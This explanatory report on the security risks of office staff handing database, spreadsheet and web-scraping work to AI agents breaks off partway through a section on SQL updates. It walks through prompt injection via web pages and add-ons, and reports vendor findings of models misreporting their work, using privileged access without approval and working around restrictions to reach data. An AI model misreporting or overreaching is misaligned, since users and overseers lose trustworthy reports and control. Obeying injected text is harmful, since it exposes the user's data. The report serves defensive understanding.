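# Security risks when non-specialist staff delegate database, spreadsheet and web-scraping work to AI agents

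## How an AI agent carries out a delegated technical task

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, query databases, edit files or browse the web. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) dates the practical use of agents in software development to the autumn of 2025. Non-specialist staff, who may be experts in their own field but have no professional training in software, data engineering or security, now also give agents work that used to go to a database administrator or a developer.

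The security risk arises because the agent normally works with the employee's own access to company systems, and the employee often cannot understand what the agent did with that access.

### An example: the wholesaler's customer list

An analyst at an invented wholesaler with 4,800 business customers wants to know which 240 of them, one in twenty, are most likely to leave. She knows the customers and the trade well, but she does not write code or database queries. She gives the whole job to an agent. It has four stages:

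1. Query: the agent searches the company's database for the 240 customers.
2. Workbook: the agent puts them into a spreadsheet file for the sales team.
3. Websites: the agent visits the customers' own websites and adds notes on each business.
4. Dashboard: the agent publishes the result as a web page of charts and tables that colleagues can open.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tools are what allow the model to read files, run commands and reach outside services. A program around the model, which developers call a harness, turns the model's requests into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Other agents follow much the same order:

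1. Request. The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The combined text is the prompt.
2. Plan. The model works out what to do next. Codex has a tool for writing down a task plan and updating it as the work goes on.
3. Tool call. The model either writes a message to the user or requests an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The harness carries out the action.
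4. Result. The harness adds the outcome to the prompt. This may be rows from a database, an error message or the text of a web page.
5. Next call. The model processes the longer prompt and chooses again, in light of the result.
6. Final report. The loop ends when the model produces a message that contains no tool call.

Anthropic's guide gives the example of a request to fix some failing software tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It then writes a closing message saying that the tests pass. A quick question may need one or two such rounds, and a complex task may need dozens. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Anthropic's developer kit sets no default limit on the number of rounds or their cost.

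A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The model may then receive only a condensed form of a condition the analyst set at the start, such as "leave out the customers we are in dispute with".

The agent's final message deserves particular care because it is the part that a non-specialist reads. Bolin points out that an agent's output is "not limited to the assistant message". The main output is often the changes the agent made to files, settings or records. The final message is the model's description of those changes, and it can be incomplete or wrong.

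### How this differs from a chatbot and from a macro

When a chatbot suggests code, a person has to copy it, run it and check the result, so that person sees any error. With an agent, the harness runs the code and returns any error to the model, and the agent tries to correct the problem before it responds to the user. Vyskočil and colleagues count this self-correction among the main benefits of agents, but they also label each of these benefits a risk because it can work against the user. A query that failed four times and ran on the fifth attempt can look the same to the analyst as one that was correct on the first.

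A spreadsheet macro, which is a recorded sequence of steps, runs without a person at each step, but the steps are fixed. A colleague in IT can read and test it once and expect the same steps next month. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* explains that in automated workflows generally, the developer decides in advance how many steps will run, whereas an agent continues until the model signals a final answer. An agent may therefore run different queries for the same request on two different days, so one good run is weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a macro.

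A macro and an AI agent also respond differently to an obstacle. A macro usually stops when it reaches a locked file. When a harness refuses one of Claude's tool calls, it returns the refusal to the model like any other result. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent usually has no identity of its own in the company's systems. Vyskočil and colleagues state that a coding agent on a personal laptop "has the same access permission as the user", and that it could therefore find and use login details stored there. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, quotes John Cranney of Secure Code Warrior, a firm that helps developers work more securely, as saying that these tools operate "within the privilege level of the developer executing them".

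Both statements concern programmers, but the same reasoning applies to office work. An agent reaches other systems through credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that give a person or program access. If the agent queries the database through the analyst's login, the database gives it the analyst's permissions. If it works in a browser where she has already signed in, websites treat its clicks as hers.

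The account therefore determines what the agent can access and change, whatever the request was. The analyst asks only about customers who may leave, but if her account can also read supplier prices or delete orders, so can the agent. Many employees hold more rights than they use. This does little harm while they do not know the rights exist or how to exercise them, but an agent can write the necessary commands.

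Some products limit this reach with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent can access. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands. Outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other systems, must enforce their own limits. Connectors, which let an agent read or act in a mailbox or database, are often MCP tools. An organisation can also give the agent an account with fewer permissions or have it ask the user before certain actions.

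### Three routes to harm

Suppose the wholesaler's customer list ends up on the public internet. The agent may have saved it in the wrong folder, which is a mistake. It may have removed the login from the dashboard because that was the easiest way to let colleagues in, which is an insecure method of doing what the analyst asked. Or it may have read a web page containing an instruction to post the list, and followed that instruction. The damage is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

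#### The agent makes a mistake

A silent error is an unintended wrong result that arrives without an error message or other visible sign. For example, the agent picks the wrong column, misreads the request or invents a detail it could not find, but the analyst sees a tidy table with 240 rows and a message that the work is complete.

The agent's final message may also mislead the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, such as claims of checks that never took place. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI set a task that called for a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI warns that the coding tasks do not show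 how often misreporting happens in ordinary use.

#### The agent chooses an insecure way to do what the user asked

Here the result can be entirely correct, with the right 240 customers and a dashboard that opens. The security weakness lies in how the agent produced it, for example by writing a password into a file or creating a link that works for anyone who has it. The analyst sees a working page, but the setting that exposes it is on a screen that she has no reason to open and might not understand.

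An agent may also overreach, which means taking an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. When OpenAI simulated its staff using Astra for engineering tasks, the model sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automations broader permissions than they needed, although OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

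OpenAI also tested its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. With the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra produced a harmful outcome in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%. Without that policy, the rates were 3.4% and 18.8%. Harmful outcomes include unauthorised purchases, messages to outsiders and exfiltration, which means sending data outside the owner's control without authorisation. The figures combine plain mistakes with insecure choices, and they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary office work because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult.

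#### Outside text redirects the agent

Prompt injection is text that someone deliberately places in a page, file, message or database record to influence an agent, which wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, the agent reads a customer's website, takes an extra action that hidden text called for, and then finishes the notes the analyst requested. She may see nothing unusual, since even if the software displays each step, the extra action is only one line among dozens.

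Lazzaro describes a 2025 case in which a hacker altered the official add-on for Amazon's Q coding assistant and planted an instruction to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems. The altered version passed Amazon's checks and was publicly available for two days. Amazon said no customer resources were affected, and the hacker reportedly wanted to embarrass the company more than to carry out an attack.

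### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of web pages and its own earlier reasoning as a single stream of text. Labels mark the source of each part. The model should use text from a tool as information but should not follow instructions in it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models do not reliably go by these labels. The researchers built classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate whom the model treats as the speaker. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mainly as a user's request, even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. The models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family,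 are older than those on sale in late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The explanation may still hold, because newer models also receive instructions and data together.

A defence is also more trustworthy if the model can identify where text came from, because it can then ignore any order in a web page, however the attacker words it. A model that has only learned what common attacks look like is vulnerable to new ones. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on such learned patterns. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) covers a result that fits their view: training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

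How much an injected instruction can achieve depends on the access the agent inherits. "The agent already has the permissions it needs", a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The attacker only has to get the agent to use them. A browser agent gives the attacker more options because, as Anthropic notes, it can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Add-ons such as MCP servers can also carry injected instructions. Of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged as suspicious between July and October 2026, 22% contained prompt injection or similar tampering with tool descriptions.

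### Vendors' defences in late 2026

The laboratories' own documents show a large improvement within the year. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker intended.

VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 in 31% of tests before safeguards engaged. In coding, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. Anthropic reported that the largest gains in agent safety for its successor, Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus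 5.5, published in September, shows that model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Non-specialists are also likely to use Opus 5.5. According to Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic still recommended starting with Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work even after it launched the more advanced Fable 5.2 in November.

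OpenAI reports that in its internal tests Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. A harder test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated chance that at least one attempt would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The two Astra results differ partly because the internal figure is an average over single queries, while the Gray Swan figure counts a scenario as lost if any of the 15 attempts succeeds. The Gray Swan method better reflects the position of an attacker who can plant text in many places. OpenAI's 8.5% may not be comparable with Anthropic's 2.0%, because the two sets of attacks may differ.

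These rates depend on the model and the product, so an employee who uses an older model, or a tool without the vendor's safeguards, does not get the same protection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Cranney told Lazzaro the same month that every new input an agent receives adds a possible way in. The wholesaler's agent takes input from the websites of 240 other companies.

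## Who delegates technical work to agents, and what they ask for

Most people who give technical work to agents are still software developers, but use among other staff is growing faster. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies published in June 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people use Codex. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product. Both studies use records of what people asked an agent to do rather than employees' memories, but each comes from the company that sells the product it examines.

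### How the Codex study classifies users

The study compares three populations:

- Individual users have a free or paid personal account.
- Organisational users have an account on a Business or Enterprise plan.
- OpenAI workers use Codex inside the company, with no usage limits and regular training.

The analyst at the wholesaler would normally belong to the organisational group. If she did the work on a personal account without approval, which is a form of shadow AI, she would appear among the individual users.

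Within each population, an automated classifier labels every request as software development, other work or personal use. Each user is then classed as a developer, general knowledge worker or personal user, based on the label given to most of their requests over 30 days. The researchers checked the labels against job titles for a small sample of employees and found that over 90% of engineers were classed as developers and over 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers.

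"Non-developer" in this study is only a rough stand-in for "non-specialist", because the method sorts people by what they ask for rather than by their training. A marketer who mainly asks Codex to write code counts as a developer, and an engineer who mainly asks for memos counts as a knowledge worker. The non-specialists who delegate the most technical work may therefore be counted as developers.

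### Fast growth from a small base

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developer users rose 137-fold among individual accounts, 189-fold among organisational accounts and 12-fold among OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI thinks the last figure is lower because its staff already used Codex more than most people did in August 2025.

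These multiples need careful interpretation because the study's growth chart sets August 2025 at 1 and gives no starting number. A 189-fold rise could mean hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. Few people outside software would have chosen Codex when OpenAI first released it in April 2025, because it ran only from a command line, where the user types instructions as text. The desktop apps came later. The chart's non-developer line also combines knowledge workers with personal users, some of whom are working on hobbies or household finances.

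The researchers grouped users by the requests they made in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, which may also distort the growth figures. If that rule leaves out people who tried Codex in 2025 and gave up, the starting number is too low and the growth looks faster than it was.

The levels are much more modest. The figures below, for the 28 days before mid-June 2026, cover people active on either ChatGPT or Codex and measure output in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and generates.

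| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual users who used Codex at all | under 1% |
| Organisational users who used Codex at all | 17.3% |
| Codex's share of the average engineer's output | 26.8% |
| Codex's share of the average data or analytics specialist's output | 15.2% |
| Codex's share of the average legal user's output | 1.9% |
| Codex's share of all legal users' output, added together | 17.6% |

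The last four rows cover organisational users at firms where OpenAI had good information on job titles. The two legal figures differ because a few people account for most of the use. Suppose a legal department has 100 lawyers, of whom 98 never use Codex and two use it for 95% of their AI output. The average share per lawyer is then 1.9%. If each of those two lawyers generates about eleven times as much AI output as a colleague, Codex produces between 17% and 18% of the department's total.

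An organisation can easily overlook this pattern. A survey of that legal department would show almost no agent use, even though two people are delegating a lot of work with whatever access their accounts have.

Use can also spread quickly once an employer encourages it. At OpenAI, Codex accounted for almost none of the AI output of legal and recruiting staff in January 2026, about 20% by early April, and roughly 75% within another month. The rise coincided with training sessions and an internal push to use Codex. OpenAI is not a typical employer, and other organisations may move more slowly, but a count of users from last quarter may already be too low.

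### What knowledge workers ask Codex to do

By early June 2026, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026). About 20% of them, or roughly one million people, were knowledge workers. This group includes designers, researchers and students as well as office staff.

Each week, 72% of these knowledge workers had Codex produce a document, image, spreadsheet or similar file. Many also asked for technical work, with 47% requesting engineering operations and 46% requesting code. Research was requested by 41%. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* reports that 42% asked for application management. The percentages overlap because one person can make several kinds of request in a week.

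Two of these categories, engineering operations and application management, matter for security because they include work that gives the agent new access or changes live records. Johnston and colleagues use the same category names, and their definition of engineering operations covers setting up computing environments, including credentials, and running scheduled jobs. Their definition of application management covers linking Codex to connectors and MCP servers, updating customer records and taking actions on websites. The totals do not show how many knowledge workers asked for such work rather than harmless tasks in the same categories.

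OpenAI's examples show more clearly what people ask for. A product manager builds a dashboard instead of asking another team for it, and a researcher writes her own script to clean a dataset. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, has Codex generate scripts that update assignments, calendars and announcements in his university's course management system. GroundVue, a company that makes public meetings searchable, uses Codex to build systems that continuously collect records from government bodies' websites and video platforms. OpenAI selected these cases to show the product at its best, so they confirm that people make such requests, but not how often or how well the work usually goes.

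OpenAI's own staff also use agents for work outside their specialism. The company reports that more than a quarter of its business staff's Codex work was engineering or coding.

Growth figures for some tasks need the same caution as the user numbers. OpenAI reports that data analysis among knowledge workers grew 110% week over week. At that rate, use would grow more than 1,600-fold in ten weeks, so the figure can only describe a short burst from a low level. Most of the analysis was data labelling, or sorting records into categories. The number of users working with PDFs and spreadsheets grew by more than 50%.

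#### Database, spreadsheet and scraping requests

The task list in Johnston and colleagues' study has separate labels for data queries, spreadsheets and browser actions, but none for web scraping. A request to collect data from websites could count as web search, market research, browser actions or software code, depending on how the user worded it.

The classifier also gives each request one main label, based on the outcome the user wanted. If the analyst asks for all four stages of her job in one message, the classifier records only one of them, so the figures omit the other three, although each exposes the company to different risks.

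Large combined requests of this kind are becoming more common. The researchers had a model estimate how long each request from a sample of individual accounts would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, so people tend to hand over the broadest part of the job before they have seen any of the agent's work on it.

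Some users do not write the detailed instructions themselves. In the week to 11 June 2026, 30.4% of organisational Codex users ran at least one skill, a reusable set of instructions for a particular task. Skills can include software and links to other systems, so a recruiter can run a colleague's skill without knowing which steps or connections it contains.

### Occupations and tasks in the Claude Code study

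Anthropic's study comes closer to counting non-specialists because it tries to identify the user's occupation separately from the task. It covers sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model looked for clues to occupation in each session, such as file names, specialist vocabulary and references to court filings or financial reports. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job. If a lawyer builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the session counts as legal work, whereas the Codex study could well count the same lawyer as a developer.

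The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts and media, management and the sciences. Among the non-software groups, management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest. The size of each group is uncertain because the count excludes the other 30% of sessions, including those where employees gave few clues about their jobs.

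What people asked for also changed over the seven months:

| Main purpose of the session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Data analysis and writing | about 10% | about 20% |

Operating software means deploying it, configuring it, running data pipelines or monitoring systems. The increase in this work matters for security because the agent is acting on systems that are already running. A mistake in a live configuration can take effect at once, whereas a faulty draft script may do nothing until someone runs it.

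These shares combine all occupations. The study does not break the trend down by occupation either, so the rise in operating software could come mostly from professional developers. The "data analysis" category also does not separate queries to a company database from work on a file that the user supplied.

Developers also dominate an earlier Anthropic analysis, with data to early 2026, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. Business intelligence, sales, finance and several other fields each accounted for at most a few percent. Software companies use that interface to build products, so the figures may understate use by office staff, who mostly work in ready-made apps.

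### What surveys of office workers add

Surveys could fill the gap because they reach people who use any vendor's product or none, but so far they ask about AI in broad terms. The Irish Times' *AI should give us more room for the human* (2026) reports on an October 2026 Deloitte survey of 25,000 employees. Only a quarter of UK adults used AI tools every day in their jobs. The most common uses were searching for information, writing emails, checking facts and creating summaries, none of which requires an agent with access to a database. The same article cites Microsoft's finding that 16% of AI users are "superusers", who make advanced use of agents, among other things.

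Slack's *The New AI Advantage* reports on a survey of 5,000 desk workers in several countries, with results to April 2025. It found that 23% had directed an agent to complete work for them. Of those who used AI, 96% had used it for a task they could not otherwise have done. Slack calls this "vibe coding", a term that normally means building software by describing it in plain language, but the 96% would also include someone who asked for help with a logo. The Japanese version of the report, *調査で見えてきた AI の新たなメリット* (Sarasohn, 2025), mentions spreadsheet analysis as an example of work that people now do without a specialist, but gives no figure for it. Slack's parent company sells AI agents, and agents have changed a great deal since the survey.

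Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026. Although 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Of the agent users, 97% had AI write code to analyse data. The respondents handle data for a living and had signed up for a study that offered them access to Claude, so the results are weak evidence about office staff in general. The survey does suggest that even people with good reason to use an agent were slow to adopt one.

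A recruitment notice for a similar study at MIT lists collecting and cleaning datasets from the web among the things Claude Code can do, but does not show how many researchers use it that way.

A brief search found no independent survey of office workers that counts database, spreadsheet or scraping tasks separately, so this evidence can't establish how many analysts, marketers or lawyers delegate these tasks to agents. The vendors' records show that people make such requests and that the broader categories that include them are growing.

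### How often the work succeeds

Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended or ask users whether they were satisfied, so it used a model to assess from each transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain firm evidence, such as passing software tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

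| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Code-producing, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Code-producing, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All kinds, user rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| All kinds, user rated intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The verified rate was 34%, but many of the other 66% of sessions may have lacked firm evidence rather than failed. The gap between 34% and 29% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Developers routinely run tests and save versions of their code. People in other occupations do this less, so some of their successful sessions may have gone unverified.

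User confirmation can also inflate the verified rate, because people who cannot read the code can confirm only that the result looked right to them. Managers had the highest verified rate, slightly above software occupations. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

Despite these doubts, this is the best available evidence that people outside software can get technical work done with an agent. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. But the result covers people who chose to use Claude Code, a product built for programmers. A sales manager who picked it up in early 2026 was probably more comfortable with technology than most of her colleagues.

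#### What the expertise rating measures

The difference between novices and everyone else is larger than the difference between occupations. The model rated each user on a five-point scale based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

The rating applies to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner at that task. In Anthropic's other example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert because they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case at month end.

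Anthropic compared sessions by people in the same broad occupational group, matched on type, subject, month and estimated value. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for the other levels.

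The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because the model rated both from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has less reason to correct the user, so the user may appear more expert. Anthropic's comparisons reduce some other sources of bias but cannot remove this one.

### Domain expertise and technical expertise

The accountant has domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject and of what a correct result should look like. Technical expertise is knowledge of how the software, data and access controls work. A user can reach the top of Anthropic's scale through domain expertise alone, so a high rating is not evidence that they could spot an insecure setting.

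The analyst at the wholesaler is in much the same position as the accountant. She could answer the questions in the middle column below, but probably not those in the right column.

| Stage | Domain question | Technical question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Has this customer left, or does it only buy at Christmas? | Can this login change records as well as read them? |
| Workbook | Which details does the sales team need? | Does the file hold data that the visible sheet does not show? |
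| Websites | Is this the right company? | What else can the agent reach while it reads the page? |
| Dashboard | Which figures should colleagues see? | Who can open the page without logging in? |

This gap matters more because of how people divide work with an agent. Anthropic had a model list the significant decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Many security choices are execution decisions. For example, when an analyst asks for a dashboard, the agent decides how to connect it to the database and where to keep the password.

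A typical request from a domain novice led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while a typical request from a domain expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. This is probably because clear, detailed instructions let the agent do more before returning to the user. For someone like the analyst, more domain expertise can therefore mean more technical activity per request without any greater ability to review it.

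Neither study measured whether the work was secure. Anthropic's tests for success would not show this, because work that does what the user asked can still be insecure. Researchers also have to test separately, by experiment, whether users notice errors in the finished work.

The studies also do not track what happens to the work after the agent delivers it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether people used the code or discarded it. This greatly affects the risk, because a faulty script deleted after an hour exposes very little, while a dashboard with the same fault that stays online for a year may expose the whole customer list.

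Models did nearly all of the classifying. Anthropic checked its labels for the type of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. Judgements about expertise and success are harder to check, and Anthropic says long sessions may be too complex for human reviewers to provide a reliable standard. OpenAI used a small model to infer job titles and estimate the length of tasks. Two university academics co-wrote the Codex study as paid contractors for OpenAI.

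## Querying a database through an agent

A company database keeps its records in tables. At the wholesaler, one table has a row for each customer, with columns for details such as name and postcode. A second table holds orders and a third holds support tickets. Every order and ticket includes a customer number, so the database can match it to the right customer.

Most such databases accept commands in SQL (Structured Query Language). A command that begins with SELECT reads data, UPDATE changes rows, DELETE removes rows and DROP can remove a whole table. This query lists the orders placed since the start of 2026:

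```sql
SELECT customer_id, order_date, amount
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-01-01';
```

The WHERE line is the condition. Without it, the query returns every order the company has ever recorded.

When the analyst asks a question in English, the agent translates it into SQL, a task that researchers call text-to-SQL.

### The procedure

#### 1. Choose the account

Giving the agent the analyst's own login is the riskier choice, because the agent can then change or delete whatever she can. Its advantage is that it works immediately and she needs no help from IT.

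A read-only account is safer because the database itself rejects commands that would change or delete data. Telling the agent "do not change anything" gives weaker protection, since the agent may misread the instruction or lose it when the harness shortens a long conversation. The drawback is that a database administrator has to create the account. The administrator can also restrict what the agent reads:

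| Restriction | Benefit | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Prevents changes and deletions | The agent can still read everything the account covers |
| Copy of the data | Keeps mistakes and slow queries away from live records | The copy may be out of date and needs the same protection as the original |
| Restricted columns | Hides details such as bank accounts and contact names | Someone must work out which columns the task needs |
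| Restricted rows | Limits the agent to, for example, one sales region | Totals for the whole company come out too low, with no error message |

*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database provider Supabase, goes further and recommends never connecting an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records a business runs on. It suggests using development databases or anonymised data instead. An analyst can't learn from invented customers which real ones are about to leave, but the agent could write and test its query on the invented data, and a colleague in IT could then run the finished query on the real data.

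Restricting columns suits her task well because the agent needs only customer numbers, order dates and amounts to rank the customers, and she can add the names afterwards.

#### 2. Describe the question

Staff can quickly ask an agent, "Which customers are likely to leave?" The agent may suggest useful warning signs, but it also has to decide what "likely to leave" means.

A safer request defines its terms. The analyst might ask for customers whose orders fell by more than half compared with the same months last year, excluding closed accounts and customers in dispute. She should also ask for one row per customer and say how to treat returned goods. This takes longer, but she knows these rules better than the agent or the IT department does.

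#### 3. Let the agent inspect the tables

The agent needs the names of the tables and columns. The safer way to provide them is in a list with a short description of each column, so that the agent can write the query without seeing any customer's details.

Letting the agent read sample rows is the riskier choice. It can improve the query, because column names are often misleading and a status column may contain unexplained codes such as "A" and "X". However, the harness sends those rows to the model, which usually runs on a vendor's servers. Notes and other free text can also contain injected instructions. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent list the codes in a column but block its access to free text.

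#### 4. Run the query

Letting an agent run queries freely saves time because it can correct its own mistakes, but it is safer to have it show the final query, explain each condition in plain language and then run the query with limits on the number of rows and the running time. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) gives example settings from Prisma, a maker of database software, that stop a query if it returns more than 10,000 rows or takes longer than one second.

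A row limit reduces the damage from a query that returns too much, but it doesn't stop an agent from fetching a table in many small parts. The limit can also hide a mistake. If the agent limits the result to 240 rows, the analyst gets 240 rows even when the condition matched 3,000 customers. She should ask how many customers matched before the limit was applied.

#### 5. Export the result

It is safer to export only the columns the sales team needs for the 240 customers, with a copy of the query for whoever checks the work. Exporting the full tables would let the agent answer later questions without returning to the database, but the file would contain the records of all 4,800 customers, and the database's restrictions would no longer apply to it.

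### A silent error: £300 becomes £600

Suppose the analyst wants each customer's total spending alongside their support tickets. Customer 1041 has three orders of £100 and two tickets. The agent writes a query that joins the tables, which means combining rows that share a customer number:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, SUM(o.amount) AS total_spent
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
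JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.customer_id = 1041
GROUP BY c.customer_id;
```

The query returns £600, although the customer spent £300. The database has paired every order with every ticket, which gives three times two, or six, rows:

| Order | Ticket | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | £100 |
| A | 2 | £100 |
| B | 1 | £100 |
| B | 2 | £100 |
| C | 1 | £100 |
| C | 2 | £100 |

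The database gives no warning because the SQL is valid. A count of the joined rows and of the separate orders reveals the fault:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS orders
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.customer_id = 1041;
```

This returns 6 joined rows and 3 orders. The two numbers should match if the total includes each order once.

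An obvious repair is to ask the agent to "remove the duplicates", but this can produce another wrong answer. If the agent changes the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, the database adds each different amount once and returns £100, because all three orders have the same value. The correct query totals the orders and counts the tickets separately before joining them:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id,
       COALESCE(o.total_spent, 0) AS total_spent,
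       COALESCE(t.ticket_count, 0) AS ticket_count
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN (SELECT customer_id, SUM(amount) AS total_spent
           FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id) o
  ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
LEFT JOIN (SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) AS ticket_count
           FROM tickets GROUP BY customer_id) t
  ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id;
```

For customer 1041, this gives £300 and two tickets.

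The original fault would affect the full customer list unevenly. The query would return the correct total for a customer with one ticket, but five times the real amount for a customer with five. It would leave out customers with no tickets, because a plain JOIN keeps only customers who appear in every table. The ranking would therefore overstate the spending of people who complain often and omit anyone who stopped ordering without complaining, who may be the customer the analyst is looking for.

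She can catch this without reading SQL by asking the agent for the two counts, or by looking up a customer she knows in the ordering system and comparing the totals.

### How often agents write the right query

Scores on older tests overstate how well models query databases. *Spider*, a widely used benchmark, contains 10,181 questions about 200 databases. According to *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026), leading models scored 91% on *Spider* but 17–21% on *Spider 2.0*, which uses larger and more complicated company-style databases. These figures come from older models, so they mainly show how much a database's difficulty affects scores.

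Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the analyst's situation. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) gave agents 104 questions that could require data from several databases containing the kind of untidy records found in real businesses. The agents could use any method. The best agent answered correctly on the first attempt 57% of the time.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could apply a company's own definitions and reporting rules, using 1,066 examples from five areas of business. When the rules were in long business documents, the best system scored 15.9% on the English questions. This strongly supports putting the rules in the request itself, because an agent may fail to find or apply a definition in a 60-page reporting manual.

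Both benchmarks came out before GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so current products may do better. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the 43% and 84% error rates don't necessarily apply to ordinary office queries.

*BADGER* (2026) cites industry evidence that benchmark scores consistently overstate performance on live company systems. It also describes how a test may understate performance by rejecting a correct answer because the agent gave a column a different name or rounded a figure differently.

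These scores are weak evidence about security. *GROUND* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks do not focus on required filters or row-level security, which controls who can see each row. An agent could therefore score well on accuracy and still show an employee records she should not see.

### A destructive error: 240 customers become 4,800

Once she has the list, the analyst may ask the agent to mark those 240 customers as "at risk" in the database. The agent now needs permission to change records. The correct command has a condition on its last line:

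```sql
UPDATE customers
SET status = 'at risk'
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM risk_list);
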